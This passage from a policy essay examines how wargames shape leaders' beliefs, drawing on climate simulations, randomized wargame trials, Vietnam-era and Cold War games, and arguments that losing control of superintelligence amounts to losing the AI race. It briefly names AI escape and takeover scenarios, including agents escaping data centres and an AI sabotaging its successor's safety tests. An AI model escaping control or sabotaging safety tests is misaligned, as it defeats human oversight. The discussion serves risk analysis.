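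A game may also change what people value. *Building consensus for ambitious climate action* describes the *World Climate* simulation as shifting participants' values as well as their beliefs about the climate. In the United States, people who prize individual freedom and clear hierarchies generally see less climate risk than people who prize equality and interdependence. Moving someone from the first outlook to the second may be desirable, but evidence about the climate cannot show that the first outlook was an error. Similarly, a wargame that makes officials care less about national standing might lead them to slow down an AI program without making their estimates of the danger any more accurate.

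Even a carefully neutral exercise can leave people with inconsistent probabilities, as Philip Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his long study of forecasts by political experts. He had experts work through scenarios for Canada and Japan, hoping that imagining alternative futures would loosen their fixed expectations. As they considered more possibilities, they raised the probability of each without lowering the others enough, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists this confusion in its summary of the book as the danger of open-mindedness. Foxes, Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas, were more prone to it than hedgehogs, who explain events by one big idea, although foxes generally forecast better.

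Foxes also learn more from surprises than hedgehogs do. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when events went against their forecasts, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs revised their beliefs in the wrong direction. A leader who is certain that the rival is the only danger is a hedgehog on the subject. An AI wargame may therefore have the least effect on the person it was meant for, while shifting a more open-minded colleague's beliefs too far.

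Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts committed to a general theory of history tended to reject suggestions that events had nearly gone another way. Encouraging experts to explore what might have happened made some of them more open to alternatives. But the more effort they put into it, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many alternatives.

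Suppose an official considers three outcomes for the next ten years: a catastrophe caused by the country's own AI (10%), a decisive win for the rival without such a catastrophe (30%), and neither (60%). A series of games then presents several routes to the first outcome. Considering them one at a time, the official gives 5% to agents escaping from a data centre, 4% to an AI sabotaging the safety tests of its successor, 4% to automated weapons misfiring in a crisis, and 5% to everything else. These add up to 18%, which brings the total for the three outcomes to 108%. When the official scales the total back to 100%, the probability of the catastrophe is about 17%, up from 10%.

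If the games had presented routes to a rival's win instead, the same habit might have raised the official's estimate of that outcome from 30% to 42%. The estimates would then total 112%, and scaling them back to 100% would lower the figure for a home-grown catastrophe to about 9%. Learning of a route the official had overlooked would justify some increase. But if the official already knew all the routes, the gap between 17% and 9% reflects only which danger the designers chose to describe in detail.

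Paul Schoemaker (1993) argued that scenario planning, a technique in which managers prepare for several detailed futures, uses one bias to counter another: a detailed story seems more probable than it is, and this can make people less sure of an overconfident forecast. Later field experiments suggest the effect is less dependable. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*, found no overall rise or fall in experts' confidence. Instead, the experts' opinion of an investment depended on how well it fared in the scenarios they had considered, and they came to prefer more flexible options. This would be worrying in a wargame with a single script, since players' judgments could shift in whatever direction the script pointed.

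Making people add up their probabilities is a simple safeguard. In a four-year forecasting project, some participants trained in scenario development for less than an hour a year. They learned to explore assumptions, imagine best and worst cases, and check that the probabilities of all the options total 100% (Collins, in *Better forecasting*). Facilitators of AI wargames could easily ask players to do the same check at the end. It would expose the inflated probabilities, though players would still have to work out which ones to cut.

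### What researchers have measured

Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed participants in 39 World Climate sessions in eight countries between 2015 and 2017. The sessions lasted between an hour and a half and three hours and had 2,042 participants. Of these, only 42% were new to the game and returned matching, nearly complete questionnaires from before and after. The table gives their average scores on scales from 0 to 1, both for the whole group and for those who started in the lowest and highest third on each scale.

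| Scale | Everyone, before → after | Lowest third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of climate impacts | 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.88 | 1.00 → 0.98 |
| Sense of urgency | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.88 → 0.87 |
| Hope | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.78 → 0.76 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.97 → 0.95 |

The average gains were small to moderate, between 0.2 and 0.38 of a standard deviation. Rooney-Varga and colleagues think that people with high scores had little room to improve. Part of the pattern probably also arose because people who score unusually low or high on a questionnaire tend to score closer to the average the next time, whatever happens in between. Without a comparison group that answered twice and did not play, nobody can say how much of the gain in the lowest third came from World Climate. This effect does not explain why the overall average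 rose, but Rooney-Varga and colleagues acknowledge that the survey itself might have prompted some of that rise.

One result comes close to showing a game correct a mistaken belief. Many people don't realize that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere will keep rising after emissions stop rising, just as a bathtub keeps filling while water runs in faster than it drains. A third of participants understood this before the game, and half did afterwards. The question has a right answer, so the change was an improvement, though half the players still got it wrong after up to three hours with the model.

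Participants whose sense of urgency grew were more likely to say that they would do more about the climate. Growing hope had a weaker link to that intention, and gains in knowledge, including understanding of the bathtub model of CO2 accumulation, had no detectable link. Participants who opposed government regulation gained at least as much as the others, which is encouraging for efforts to reach sceptics. However, an AI wargame might make an official more determined to act without improving the official's estimates.

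In *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour*, Muradova and Beauvais (2025) ran randomized online experiments with 1,738 people in Britain and 1,290 in the United States. Some participants spent 17 to 20 minutes playing a text game in which they lived through floods, fires and food shortages about a century from now. The comparison group played a fantasy game about a hero fighting winged beasts. In Britain, 72% of the climate players said they had imagined how their future selves would feel, against 49% of the fantasy players. The climate players also felt much more empathy, and were sadder and more helpless. Yet the climate game did little to change beliefs about climate change, support for climate policies or willingness to sign a petition, though British players did become more willing to discuss the subject.

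Muradova and Beauvais also estimated the effect of empathy itself, which seemed to strengthen environmental beliefs but make people less willing to sign the petition, so the two effects partly hid each other. Players evidently found the game absorbing and vivid, but their stated beliefs hardly changed. The trial is better evidence about cause and effect than the World Climate surveys, although a short game played alone is a poor substitute for an afternoon of negotiation, because players did not argue with anyone or have their choices tested by a climate model. Everyone in the main comparison had also read a short passage about extreme weather beforehand, so the experiment measured what the game added to a briefing, which is the useful comparison for officials who already receive plenty of briefings.

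Evidence from military teaching suggests that simulations help students remember what they learn. Rosen and Kerr (2024), in *Wargaming Preferences*, cite research by Adam Wunische in which students initially learned from both lectures and simulations, but only the simulation students retained what they learned. In their own study at the Naval War College, instructors of 17 seminars chose whether to add the Leyte Gulf game to a block of lessons on planning campaigns. Rosen and Kerr had earlier found that students who played did better on factual questions than their classmates, and better than they themselves had done before playing. But the game added six hours to the usual lessons. The extra time on the same battle could account for some of the difference, as could the enthusiasm of instructors who volunteered for the game.

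The students who played liked it. Before the course, 40% of them ranked activities such as wargames among their three preferred ways of learning, and 77% did so afterwards. All 35 players answered the second survey, but only 27 of the 63 students in the other seminars did. The players ranked the debriefing as the least useful part, although most researchers on educational games think that players learn mainly in the debriefing. A minister who leaves when the game ends may miss the part most likely to correct a false impression.

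Few studies follow up with participants months later. UMass Lowell's *How participatory simulation motivates climate action* reports interviews with 12 students between two weeks and nine months after the World Climate role-play, but only students with the largest gains in urgency were invited. Such interviews may show how a lasting change happens, but not how often. Sterman and co-authors (2025) studied 1,246 participants in a similar role-play, the Climate Action Simulation, and report gains in knowledge and engagement that lasted six months. According to Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025), many participants took climate actions that they credited to the simulation. Climate Interactive develops the simulation, so it has an interest in the result, and these participants might have acted anyway.

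Only one of these studies reaches people with real power. Climate Interactive's *New Research* (2026) covers nearly 1,000 participants in 37 sessions, including members of the US Congress, mayors and diplomats, and reports gains in their knowledge of climate solutions and in their engagement. It's the best sign so far that leaders can learn from an interactive model as students do, but these gains don't establish that participants later voted or spent money differently. C-ROADS, the model used in World Climate, closely reproduces climate records since 1850, and nobody has a comparable model of how AI systems escape control. Delegates in World Climate can therefore learn from the model that a pledge is too small, whereas the outcomes of an AI wargame reflect only what its designer, or a facilitator with dice, thinks would happen.

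### Running a wargame as an experiment

A wargame can serve as an experiment if researchers change one feature between groups and keep the rest the same. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends games for studying rare events, for which real evidence is hard to observe. Loss of control of AI is such an event, though the paper is not about it.

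CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a randomised trial of this kind from early 2023. Its 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They led an invented country, Green State, whose ally had a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same information about the crisis, except that it told only one group how far Purple State had adopted AI. Purple State's moves followed a fixed script and became steadily more violent. In the first round, each player picked three of 24 possible responses, which covered diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure.

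The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of the players in each combined several kinds of response. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI inevitably makes crises more dangerous, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. With about 15 players in each group, a trial reliably detects only very large differences, such as 25% of one group choosing an option and 75% of the other. In discussion, players who knew little about Purple State's AI wanted more diplomacy to find out about it than the other group did, and this difference might have shown up in the choices of a larger sample.

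The International Crisis Wargame is larger, with results from 580 players reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). Some groups learned that their own nuclear command system might be vulnerable to hackers, and some had a cyber weapon to use against the enemy's. Overconfidence in their own cyber weapons was the greater danger, because it encouraged players to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Fear about their own vulnerability did not lead players straight to using nuclear weapons first. The risk from one's own AI program is a different subject, but the result fits the broader finding that people trust what they think they control. The same researchers had earlier used the game in *Wargaming as a Methodology* (2021) to argue that wargamers can adopt the methods of social science, which they have often resisted.

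A controlled experiment can still be unrealistic. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), from the Hoover Institution, recommends players who resemble real decision-makers, enough repetitions to rule out a fluke, and rules that do not favour a particular outcome. It also says that senior officials often rely on lessons from games they have played, and that organisations have changed a game's rules to get the result they wanted. Publishing the script and planned measurements beforehand would make such changes easier to spot.

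### A test of the discount

An experiment on the discount could apply the source-neutral test by having each participant answer two questions privately, some days apart, mixed in with questions on unrelated subjects. How much would you spend to remove a 5% chance that an accident with your own country's AI kills 20,000 people? How much would you spend to remove a 5% chance that a rival's AI kills the same number? Both questions have to specify that the money removes the danger completely, without a pause in the home program, because a pause would also help the rival.

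A participant who would spend $6 billion on the home-grown danger and $10 billion on the foreign one has a *d* of 0.6 by this measure. If the answers after a game are $9 billion and $15 billion, the participant has become more alarmed about both dangers, but *d* is still 0.6. Answers of $9 billion and $10 billion would mean the discount had almost disappeared. Answers of $6 billion and $6.5 billion would mean the same, but the game would have worked by reducing fear of the rival. A questionnaire that covered only loss of control would not detect this correction.

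The game would put every group through the same crisis, with 20,000 deaths and the same damage to the economy. In the second turn, half the groups would learn that the AI had escaped from one of their own country's laboratories, and the other half would learn that the rival had used it against them. Each player would record a preferred response before any discussion. In both cases, players must be told that the attack has ended and that the rival gained no lasting advantage. Otherwise, they could reasonably treat the rival's attack as the greater loss. A third version, in which the AI escapes from the rival's laboratory by accident, would show whether players respond to the foreign source or to the hostile intent. CSIS invented the countries in its game to keep out players' opinions of real ones. This game should name real countries, because those opinions may help produce the discount.

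Half the groups in each version would read the same material and discuss it for the same length of time instead of playing, so that any extra change among the players came from playing. Some participants should also skip the first questionnaire, as Rooney-Varga and colleagues suggest for World Climate, to check whether answering it changes later responses.

Six months later, another organisation would ask everyone similar questions about a new danger, such as an electricity grid failure, without mentioning the game. If the players' *d* had moved closer to 1 and stayed there, and the readers' had not, the game would have debiased the players somewhat. If both groups had changed equally, a cheaper briefing would be enough.

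Players in a room influence one another, so the experiment would need many more groups than most AI wargames have had for a single scenario. On ordinary assumptions, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 24 groups of ten across the two main versions, plus 12 for the third. If only 42% of participants returned usable questionnaires, as in World Climate, the researchers would have to recruit about 570 people to get the 240 needed for the two main versions. Few governments would release that many serving officials, so the first trial would probably have to use war college students and retired officials.

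## Whether governments have acted on what their wargames showed

An experiment with students and retired officials can measure what the participants say and choose, but not what a government does afterwards. To learn that, researchers have to compare past wargames with the decisions that followed. A game changed a decision if its result reached people with the power to decide, if those people then acted differently, and if they would not have done so anyway. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what they would have done without the game.

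### Sigma and the war in Vietnam

The best-known case of leaders receiving a warning about their own plan comes from Vietnam. Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon ran ten games on Southeast Asia under the name Sigma. According to the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), teams of officials played governments and described their moves in written messages, and a control team of experts decided what happened next.

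Two of the games took place in 1964, while President Johnson was deciding whether to bomb North Vietnam. Walt Rostow, who ran policy planning at the State Department, believed that Hanoi would call off the war in the South if American bombers threatened its new industry. An interagency committee under Robert H. Johnson, a State Department official, examined the idea and concluded on 1 March that it would not work. Before the committee finished, Rostow told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that bombing could make Hanoi stop, and the surviving files contain no evidence that he told Rusk what the committee concluded.

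The Pentagon then tested the idea in a game, Sigma I-64, held from 6 to 9 April. Three teams of about 15 players represented the United States with South Vietnam, North Vietnam with the Viet Cong, and China (Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*). Most players were lieutenant colonels to brigadier generals, or civilians of similar rank. When the American team bombed the North, the North Vietnamese team sent more troops south. The American team then had to choose between a much larger war, which might bring in China, and a retreat that would damage its credibility.

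Sigma II-64, in September, drew far more senior players, including the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the Air Force chief, General Curtis LeMay. General Earle Wheeler, the country's top military officer, led the North Vietnamese side. Schneider, a political scientist who studies the games, said in a Hoover Institution interview that a working group met daily and made recommendations to the senior players, who met less often. This game also ended in stalemate.

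Some of the forecasts look strikingly accurate. In the game, the officer playing the president landed Marines in Vietnam on 26 February 1965, and Johnson landed them on 8 March. But the players on the American side knew what their colleagues were planning, so their good guesses about American moves are not very surprising. The forecast that bombing would fail is more impressive, because it depended on how much bombing North Vietnam would endure. Even so, Schneider told a Hoover Institution (2024) panel that accurate prediction is not what makes a game good.

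Schneider and Ganz (2024) write in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that George Ball, the under secretary of state, and John McCone, the director of the CIA, recorded that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing and escalation. The evidence about Ball is strong. He asked Rusk why the United States was considering air attacks when a game had just shown that they did not work, and he seems never to have got an answer. On 5 October he sent Rusk, Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara a long memorandum with four options, including a political settlement. Nobody discussed it formally until 7 November, when it went to a working group of the National Security Council (State Department's *Editorial Note*).

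McCone's record is more mixed. On 3 March, a month before the first 1964 game, he wrote that bombing the North would not win the war in the South while South Vietnamese politics kept deteriorating. By late May, after the game, he was urging the president's advisers to "go in hard" if they attacked the North, and he thought air strikes might be conclusive. He attended one session of Sigma II, and a former assistant recalled that he hated war games. Sigma may have lowered his confidence, but it did not stop him from recommending air strikes.

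According to Schneider and Ganz, critics complained that the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. Players also objected that the control team was only guessing how much bombing the North could endure and how angry the American public would become. The objection was fair, since nobody could have calculated these things, but the advocates of bombing were guessing about them too and did not hold their own guesses to the same standard.

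Accounts differ on whether the president heard the results. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that they got past McNamara's desk. Robert Johnson, the committee chairman, thought the president had probably read them (Kempster 1985, *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*). Schneider said on a Hoover Institution podcast (2024) that H. R. McMaster, a retired general who wrote a book on the period, suspects the administration used the games to make the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, feel consulted. If McMaster is right, the administration may never have meant the results to guide policy.

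Warnings that did not come from games had no more effect. The working group that received Ball's memorandum was supposed to recommend how to expand the war, not whether to. Its intelligence panel judged that bombing would probably fail to make Hanoi give up. On 19 November Rusk, McNamara and the group's chairman briefed the president without mentioning those doubts, and the final report left them out. Ford, in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, concludes that the agency's analysts judged the war remarkably well, though he had played in the April game and helped write a critique of the bombing plan for McCone.

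The president may have expected bombing to fail even without Sigma. On 30 December 1964 he cabled his ambassador in Saigon: "I have never felt that this war will be won from the air." He concluded that he might have to send more ground troops. In February 1965 the Viet Cong killed eight Americans at Pleiku, and sustained bombing began within a month. By the end of 1967 about half a million Americans were in Vietnam.

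The decision seems to have depended more on how bad leaders thought a Communist victory would be. In March 1964 the National Security Council wrote the domino theory into policy, stating that most of Southeast Asia would fall or bend to Communism if South Vietnam did. It did not ask the CIA's senior estimators about the theory until weeks later. They replied that the rest of the region, except perhaps Cambodia, would probably not fall quickly, and the reply had no visible effect. At the Hoover panel the historian Mark Moyar argued that the president expected an awful war and thought the alternative far worse. Gelb and Betts (1979) likewise argue in *The Irony of Vietnam* that American leaders knew what toll the war would take.

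In the model of the choice, Sigma gave leaders evidence that their own plan would fail. But their decision depended on how harmful the rival's win would be, which Sigma did not test, so a leader could have accepted everything the players found and still gone to war. Robert Johnson said policymakers felt they had no alternative, and he admitted his own committee could not suggest a strategy that would have prevented a Communist victory.

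This explanation only partly excuses the process. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2b*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, officials in Washington did not face the question of what bombing would achieve and what it would cost in any of their discussions early that autumn. If leaders had weighed those costs and accepted them, they would presumably have discussed them.

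### Russia and the Baltic states

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, RAND gamed an invasion of Estonia and Latvia on a paper map divided into hexagons. Regnier's *Preparing for War* describes a typical run, in which about 20 people played for NATO and 10 for Russia, while RAND analysts turned their decisions into game moves. In all 24 runs, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga within 36 to 60 hours. The researchers recommended that NATO station about seven brigades in the region, three of them with heavy armour.

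RAND briefed the Pentagon and NATO's international staff on the result, played the game with American commanders in Europe and members of a congressional commission, and published a short report that became one of its most downloaded. NATO's secretary general sent the report to every member's ambassador. In February 2016 a member of the House Armed Services Committee asked General Philip Breedlove, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, how to meet RAND's recommendations. That July, at a summit in Warsaw, NATO decided to send four multinational battalions to Poland and the Baltic states.

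Several writers credit the game with shaping the deployment. But a brigade usually has at least three battalions, so NATO sent less than a fifth of what RAND had asked for. NATO also had other reasons to send troops. The Baltic governments had requested them for years, Poland wanted 10,000 troops on its soil, and Russia had just seized part of a neighbouring country. Latvia's defence minister said NATO already knew about the weakness RAND had found. The French ambassador to NATO described the Warsaw decision as a compromise between the Baltic requests and the risk of provoking Russia.

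Regnier calls direct influence "particularly elusive". She argues instead that the game made deployment easier to imagine and justify, and says it doesn't matter to her argument whether officials changed their minds or used the result to support what they already thought. But judging whether a game can correct leaders' beliefs depends on knowing which happened, and the published record doesn't show that.

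She also thinks the design made Russia's victory nearly certain. The game covered one region and left out diplomacy, nuclear weapons and retaliation elsewhere. Another critic pointed out that Russian armies depend heavily on railways and would have had to stop for supplies. These objections resemble the complaints about Sigma, but the result spread anyway. Breedlove warned that a study's findings depend on how the problem is set up, but in 2019 he cited the game in a report calling for stronger deterrence.

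The game's simple numbers probably helped, because a politician can repeat "sixty hours" and "seven brigades" without having read the report. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, held a two-day exercise with 50 senior American and European officials and reached similar conclusions. That exercise offered insights but no firm recommendation, and Regnier found no sign that NATO used it afterwards. This is only one comparison, and RAND's reputation may also explain the difference.

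### Nuclear war in 1983

In June 1983 American officials played Proud Prophet, a secret game in which a war with the Soviet Union escalated until nuclear weapons had ruined the world. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game shocked the participants and helped move American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. If so, Proud Prophet is the most successful of these cases, because its warning concerned America's own war plans.

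Much of the support for the claim comes from Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who took part in the game and described it in his book *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). Bracken relies largely on recollection, and the Pentagon has released only a heavily redacted version of the official report. A revised war plan or a directive citing the game would settle whether it influenced policy. Without one, the strongest argument that it did is that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, took part and could have acted on what they saw.

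President Reagan's behaviour is weak evidence that Proud Prophet influenced him, because so much else frightened him that year. On 10 October he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Later that autumn Weinberger and Vessey briefed him on the actual war plan, which he called "a most sobering experience". They may also have described the game to him, but nothing in his diary entry suggests it. He had also hated nuclear weapons for years, and had announced his missile defence plan in March, before the game.

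In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In its script, the war ended on 11 November with almost nothing left to destroy (National Security Archive). *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) quotes a line from the exercise, in which Blue was NATO and Orange its enemy: "Blue's use of nuclear weapons did not stop Orange's aggression." NATO's planners were practising nuclear escalation five months after Proud Prophet, and they had written a script in which it failed. Either the lesson of Proud Prophet had spread quickly, or many of them already believed it.

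Reagan's reaction to Able Archer was different, because it concerned how the Soviets had seen a real exercise. American intelligence later reported signs that Moscow had feared an actual attack, though the agencies disagreed about how serious the fear was. Reagan concluded that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat" and wanted to discuss it with Soviet leaders in person (National Security Archive (2013)). He was revising his view of the Soviets. Accounts that combine the game, the film, the briefing and the scare into one story of a president shocked into peace obscure this difference and make it impossible to tell what Proud Prophet contributed.

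### A pandemic exercise and its to-do list

Britain's Exercise Cygnus is much better documented. Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people, including ministers, civil servants, health officials and local emergency planners, simulated the worst weeks of an influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons. The government did not publish it until October 2020, after a newspaper obtained a copy.

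The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in its first report (2024), checked whether officials had acted on those lessons. By June 2020, several months into the pandemic, they had completed only eight of the 22. The finished work included a draft bill giving ministers emergency powers, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020, but much of the work on extra capacity in social care remained undone. The Inquiry found that preparing for a possible no-deal Brexit had drawn staff away from pandemic planning.

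Even a complete list might not have helped enough, because the government had prepared for influenza, which the Inquiry judged to be the wrong pandemic. Officials accepted the exercise's findings, so disbelief was not the main obstacle. They had more urgent work, and hardly anyone outside government could see which lessons were overdue. The Inquiry recommended that governments publish each exercise's findings within three months and an action plan within six.

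### Warnings about oneself and about rivals

RAND's warning about Russia reached parliaments and summits, but the Pentagon's warning about its own strategy apparently got no further than McNamara. A later game fits the same pattern. In the 1990s General Anthony Zinni ran Desert Crossing, a game about rebuilding Iraq after an invasion. The players found that rebuilding would be slow and very difficult, but Schneider says officials overlooked the game when they planned the real invasion.

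Millennium Challenge 2002 was an exercise with more than 13,500 participants and a budget of $250 million. General Paul van Riper, commanding an unnamed Middle Eastern country, badly damaged the American fleet with missiles and speedboats full of explosives. The organisers refloated the ships, restricted what van Riper could do, and let the American side win (Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers*).

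These cases differ in more than the kind of danger, however. The Pentagon classified Sigma, whereas RAND put its report online. The Baltic game was also a warning about NATO's own plan, since it showed that the forces already in place could not hold, but its remedy set it apart from Sigma. The table compares the cases by what acting on the result would have required.

| Game | What players found | What acting on it required | What followed |
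|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma, 1964 | Bombing would not defeat North Vietnam | Giving up the plan, with no good substitute | Escalation |
| Desert Crossing, 1990s | Rebuilding Iraq would be slow and hard | Dropping the invasion or preparing far more for its aftermath | Officials overlooked it |
| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | A weaker enemy could sink the fleet | Rethinking a favoured doctrine | Organisers restarted the exercise |
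| Baltic, 2014–15 | Russia could reach two capitals in 60 hours | Sending more troops | NATO sent a smaller force |
| Cygnus, 2016 | Britain could not cope with severe influenza | Money, staff and new plans | Eight of 22 lessons completed by June 2020 |

Governments did at least part of what the players' findings called for when that meant adding something, but little or nothing when it meant abandoning a plan they favoured. This explains the five cases a little better than the distinction between findings about the government itself and findings about a rival, because Cygnus exposed the government's own failings and still led to some action. The hypothesis was fitted to these five cases, so they cannot confirm it. If it holds, findings that call for a government to slow its own AI program will meet much more resistance than findings that call for better defences.

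Recent games about a Chinese attack on Taiwan show that even a well-publicized warning about a rival may not lead to action. Think tanks have run the games in public, members of Congress have played them, and newspapers have reported that a war would be costly and use up American munitions. Yet in 2024 Schneider and Ganz wrote that the United States had not increased its stocks of munitions in response, and that Taiwan had not significantly changed its plans for defending itself.

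The best counterexample to the pattern is the US Navy, which changed its favourite strategy for a war with Japan after wargames showed it would fail. The strategy, nicknamed the "steamroller", was to send the fleet straight across the Pacific to win one great battle and save the Philippines. Students at the Naval War College gamed the war after the First World War, and in game after game the Japanese side sank American ships far from any repair yard and took Manila before help could arrive. These failures were plain by 1933, and by the middle of the decade the Navy had adopted a more cautious plan that did not rush to Manila.

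The U.S. Navy acted on its wargames slowly and against opposition. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, told the Harvard Political Review that people with a stake in the old plan for a quick rescue of the Philippines resisted the change, such as Leonard Wood, the governor-general, who did not want to tell Filipinos that the Navy would not defend them. The games were also not the only cause of the change. A 1922 treaty had barred the United States from strengthening its bases in the Philippines and Guam, which made a quick rescue harder whatever the players found. The new strategy also gave the Navy a reason to build aircraft carriers and amphibious forces.

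An essay from the Hoover Institution traces the games' influence to the players' later careers. Navy leaders in Washington often dismissed the Naval War College's games, but the students went on to command fleets and plan campaigns, and many of them had first thought seriously about aircraft or submarines at war in a game. Schneider believes that games matter most before people have formed an opinion. McNamara more or less knew what he wanted to do in Vietnam by the time he heard about the Sigma games. Officials who had played the economist Thomas Schelling's Berlin crisis games reportedly drew on them when a real crisis came, though the evidence is what Schelling and a colleague remembered decades later.

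These cases are a biased sample. PolicyEd notes that organisations have leaked the results of games when it helped their cause, so the public is more likely to hear of games that support an organisation's budget. Historians study Sigma because its forecasts came true, and they have little reason to look for games whose players wrongly predicted disaster. When a leader drops a bad plan because of a warning, there is no failed war to explain. Leaders may therefore heed warnings about their own plans more often than these cases suggest.

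For a fairer count, researchers could take every archived game from a given decade, have people who do not know what happened later classify each game's findings and the remedy they called for, and then trace what the government did. Hoover's new wargaming collection makes this possible in principle, but it holds documents on only six of the ten Sigma games. Schneider has been unable to find the records of the 1963 game, which was scheduled for the day before the coup that overthrew South Vietnam's president.

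## Presenting loss of control as a way of losing the race

In the historical cases, governments seldom gave up a plan they favoured because a wargame had exposed its faults. Some advocates of caution therefore leave the leader's goal of winning the race unchallenged and argue that a country that builds an AI it cannot control has not won, even if it finished first. A president who wants above all to beat China can accept this argument without wanting to beat China any less.

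The argument has four steps:

1. Countries race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, in order to protect their survival and independence. Finishing first matters only as a means to that.
2. A rival that built superintelligence first, and controlled it, could take that independence away. Leaders call this outcome defeat.
3. A superintelligence that nobody controlled could take it away just as thoroughly.
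4. Leaders who fear defeat for what it would do to their country therefore have the same reason to fear loss of control, even if their own laboratories cause it.

Rendall and colleagues describe the third step in terms from international relations, where "anarchy" means that no authority rules over states. A country with superintelligence might end anarchy by ruling the others. If the AI escaped, it might end up ruling instead.

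The first step is the easiest to reject. Some leaders may care more about standing above the rival than about their country's survival, and they could regard a catastrophe that ruins both countries as a draw. Such leaders can reject the argument without being inconsistent. Few of them would defend that preference in public, though, so the argument may work better in a hearing than in a private conversation.

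### Three versions

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark argues against the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that join. Tegmark is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He writes that "the only winners will be machines" if America races China to AGI.

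The label "suicide race" depends on the claim that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Tegmark observes that the entente's supporters accept that smarter-than-human machines could take over, but expect to keep control themselves. They disagree with him about how likely a catastrophe is, and may not be discounting the risk. A new name for the race gives them no reason to change their estimate.

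In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called the proposal a growing threat to national security and accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. He also wrote that the world's leading experts agree that nobody can predict or control AGI. Expert opinion varies much more than that, so an official who has heard from other experts has an easy excuse to ignore him.

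Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, avoid this problem by taking no position on how likely loss of control is. They start from the belief of race supporters that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A system that could overwhelm the armed forces of the great powers could also overwhelm those of the country that built it. The advantage would have to come suddenly, because rivals could catch up with, or attack, a project that pulled ahead slowly. But a sudden leap would leave little time to work out how to control the system, and a race would draw resources away from that work. If race supporters are right about the military advantage, loss of control is therefore both more likely and more harmful.

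They add that the United States could race China to protect liberal democracy, keep control of the AI, and still lose that democracy at home. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over all their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is stronger than Tegmark's because supporters of racing cannot reject its premise without weakening the case for a race. It does not apply to leaders who expect AI to bring a gradual economic and military edge, which Katzke and Futerman thought was still the dominant view in American politics. A powerful system will also not necessarily turn on its owner, so the argument depends on the further claim, made by many AI researchers, that an AI with almost any unintended goal might seek power to achieve it.

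Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state threatens the survival of every other state as much by losing control of its AI as by keeping control of a sufficiently powerful one. They warn that the drive for a monopoly could hand the "final victory" to the AIs. But their conclusion differs from Tegmark's. They think voluntary pauses would fail, and expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that aims for dominance.

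Katzke and Futerman's example of a sensible attitude to risk is Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project. When scientists feared that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere, he set the highest acceptable probability at three in a million. They quote him as saying it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He thought the end of the world was far worse than losing the war, so he did not treat them as the same kind of loss.

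Roussel and colleagues leave room for Compton's view in their model of two states that either pause or race. They let the harm of an uncontrolled superintelligence exceed the value of winning safely because otherwise, they explain, the model would treat extinction as no worse than living under the rival's supremacy. By this reasoning, advocates who present loss of control as a kind of defeat understate its harm. They may be right to do so if officials would accept a weaker claim more easily.

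### Officials who use the argument

Beall (2025) made a version of the argument in testimony to a House committee on competition with China, saying that the United States was in two races. He described the first as a familiar contest with China for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and urged America to dominate it through "deregulation and acceleration". He said the second, a race toward superintelligence, "cannot be won – only survived", and suggested responding to it with a narrow dialogue with Beijing and perhaps a treaty.

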